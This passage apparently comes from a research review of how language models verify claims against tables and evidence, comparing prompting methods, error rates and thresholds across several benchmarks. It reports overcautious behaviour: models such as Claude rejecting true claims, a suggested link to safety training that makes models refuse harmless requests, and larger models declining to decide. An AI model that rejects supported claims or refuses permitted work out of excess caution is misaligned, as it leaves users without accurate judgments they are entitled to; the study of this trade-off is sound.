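The most informative prompts make the model list every part of a claim, which should stop it from skipping parts. Even with the strictest of these prompts, Gemini rejected fewer of the new false claims than of the ordinary ones, so at least some of the failures must come from misjudging a part that the model did consider. This supports the paper's conclusion about weak reasoning but weakens the idea that models fail mainly because they check only the salient constraint.

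The wording of the strict rule could also explain why models rejected some of the true claims. A claim that takes inference to check is not "explicitly" supported, so a model that follows the rule literally should reject it. When the researchers trained Qwen3 8B on compositional examples instead of changing its instructions, the model also mainly learned to reject more claims.

Liu and colleagues attribute Claude's caution to safety training, which can make models refuse harmless requests, but they didn't test this explanation. Refusing a request is different from judging that a table doesn't support a sentence. Other models also show the same pattern. GPT-5.4 has nearly the same error rates as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SciTab, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected more of the true SciTab claims than either.

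Other studies have found the same trade-off:

- On NLI4CT, Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models*, compared ways of prompting GPT-4o-mini. When it criticised and revised its own answer, it accepted 89% of true statements, but 35% of its acceptances were wrong. When it first translated the problem into symbols, it accepted 73%, and 17% of its acceptances were wrong.
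- Among the small models in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Qwen3 8B answered "not enough information" for 34% of supported claims, but accepted only 35 of the 1,025 claims for which that was the right answer. Mistral 7B accepted 179 of them.
- Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave models the same evidence for 300 claims from AVeriTeC. A model with nine billion parameters was right on 186 and a larger one from the same family on 156. The larger models tested declined to decide far more often, and were no more accurate when they did decide.
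- *SciReview* asks models to find plausible errors in scientific passages written by experts. GPT-5.4's average recall was 62%, but it fell to 10% under scoring that penalised false alarms.

A model may correctly reject a claim for the wrong reason. In a side experiment, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to check its own answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. When it rejected a wrong answer, it identified the mistake only about a quarter of the time. The main test doesn't score the model's reasons, so a model gets full credit for rejecting the breast cancer claim even if it wrongly objects to the size of the tumour.

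### Newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since April 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The closest results for these models are the SciClaimEval scores from Bao and colleagues. GPT-5.5 judged both the original and the altered evidence correctly for 69.9% of claims, a few points behind Claude Fable 5. Many of the alterations affect the most prominent part of the evidence, so these scores don't show how the two models would do on compositionally infeasible claims.

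Bao and colleagues combined the scores of three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and correctly judged both the true and false versions of 253 of 352 claims. For 96 of the others, the combined system gave both versions the same verdict, which was "supported" twice as often as "refuted". Choosing the best single threshold for the whole set raised the share of claims with both versions right only from 71.9% to 72.4%. When the researchers instead compared the two scores for each claim and accepted the version with the higher score, the share rose to about 95%.

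So the models could usually tell which version fitted the claim better, but the score that separated a good fit from a bad one differed from claim to claim. A general instruction to be stricter or more lenient can't correct for that. Comparing two versions avoids the problem, but a reader checking a published paper has only one version.
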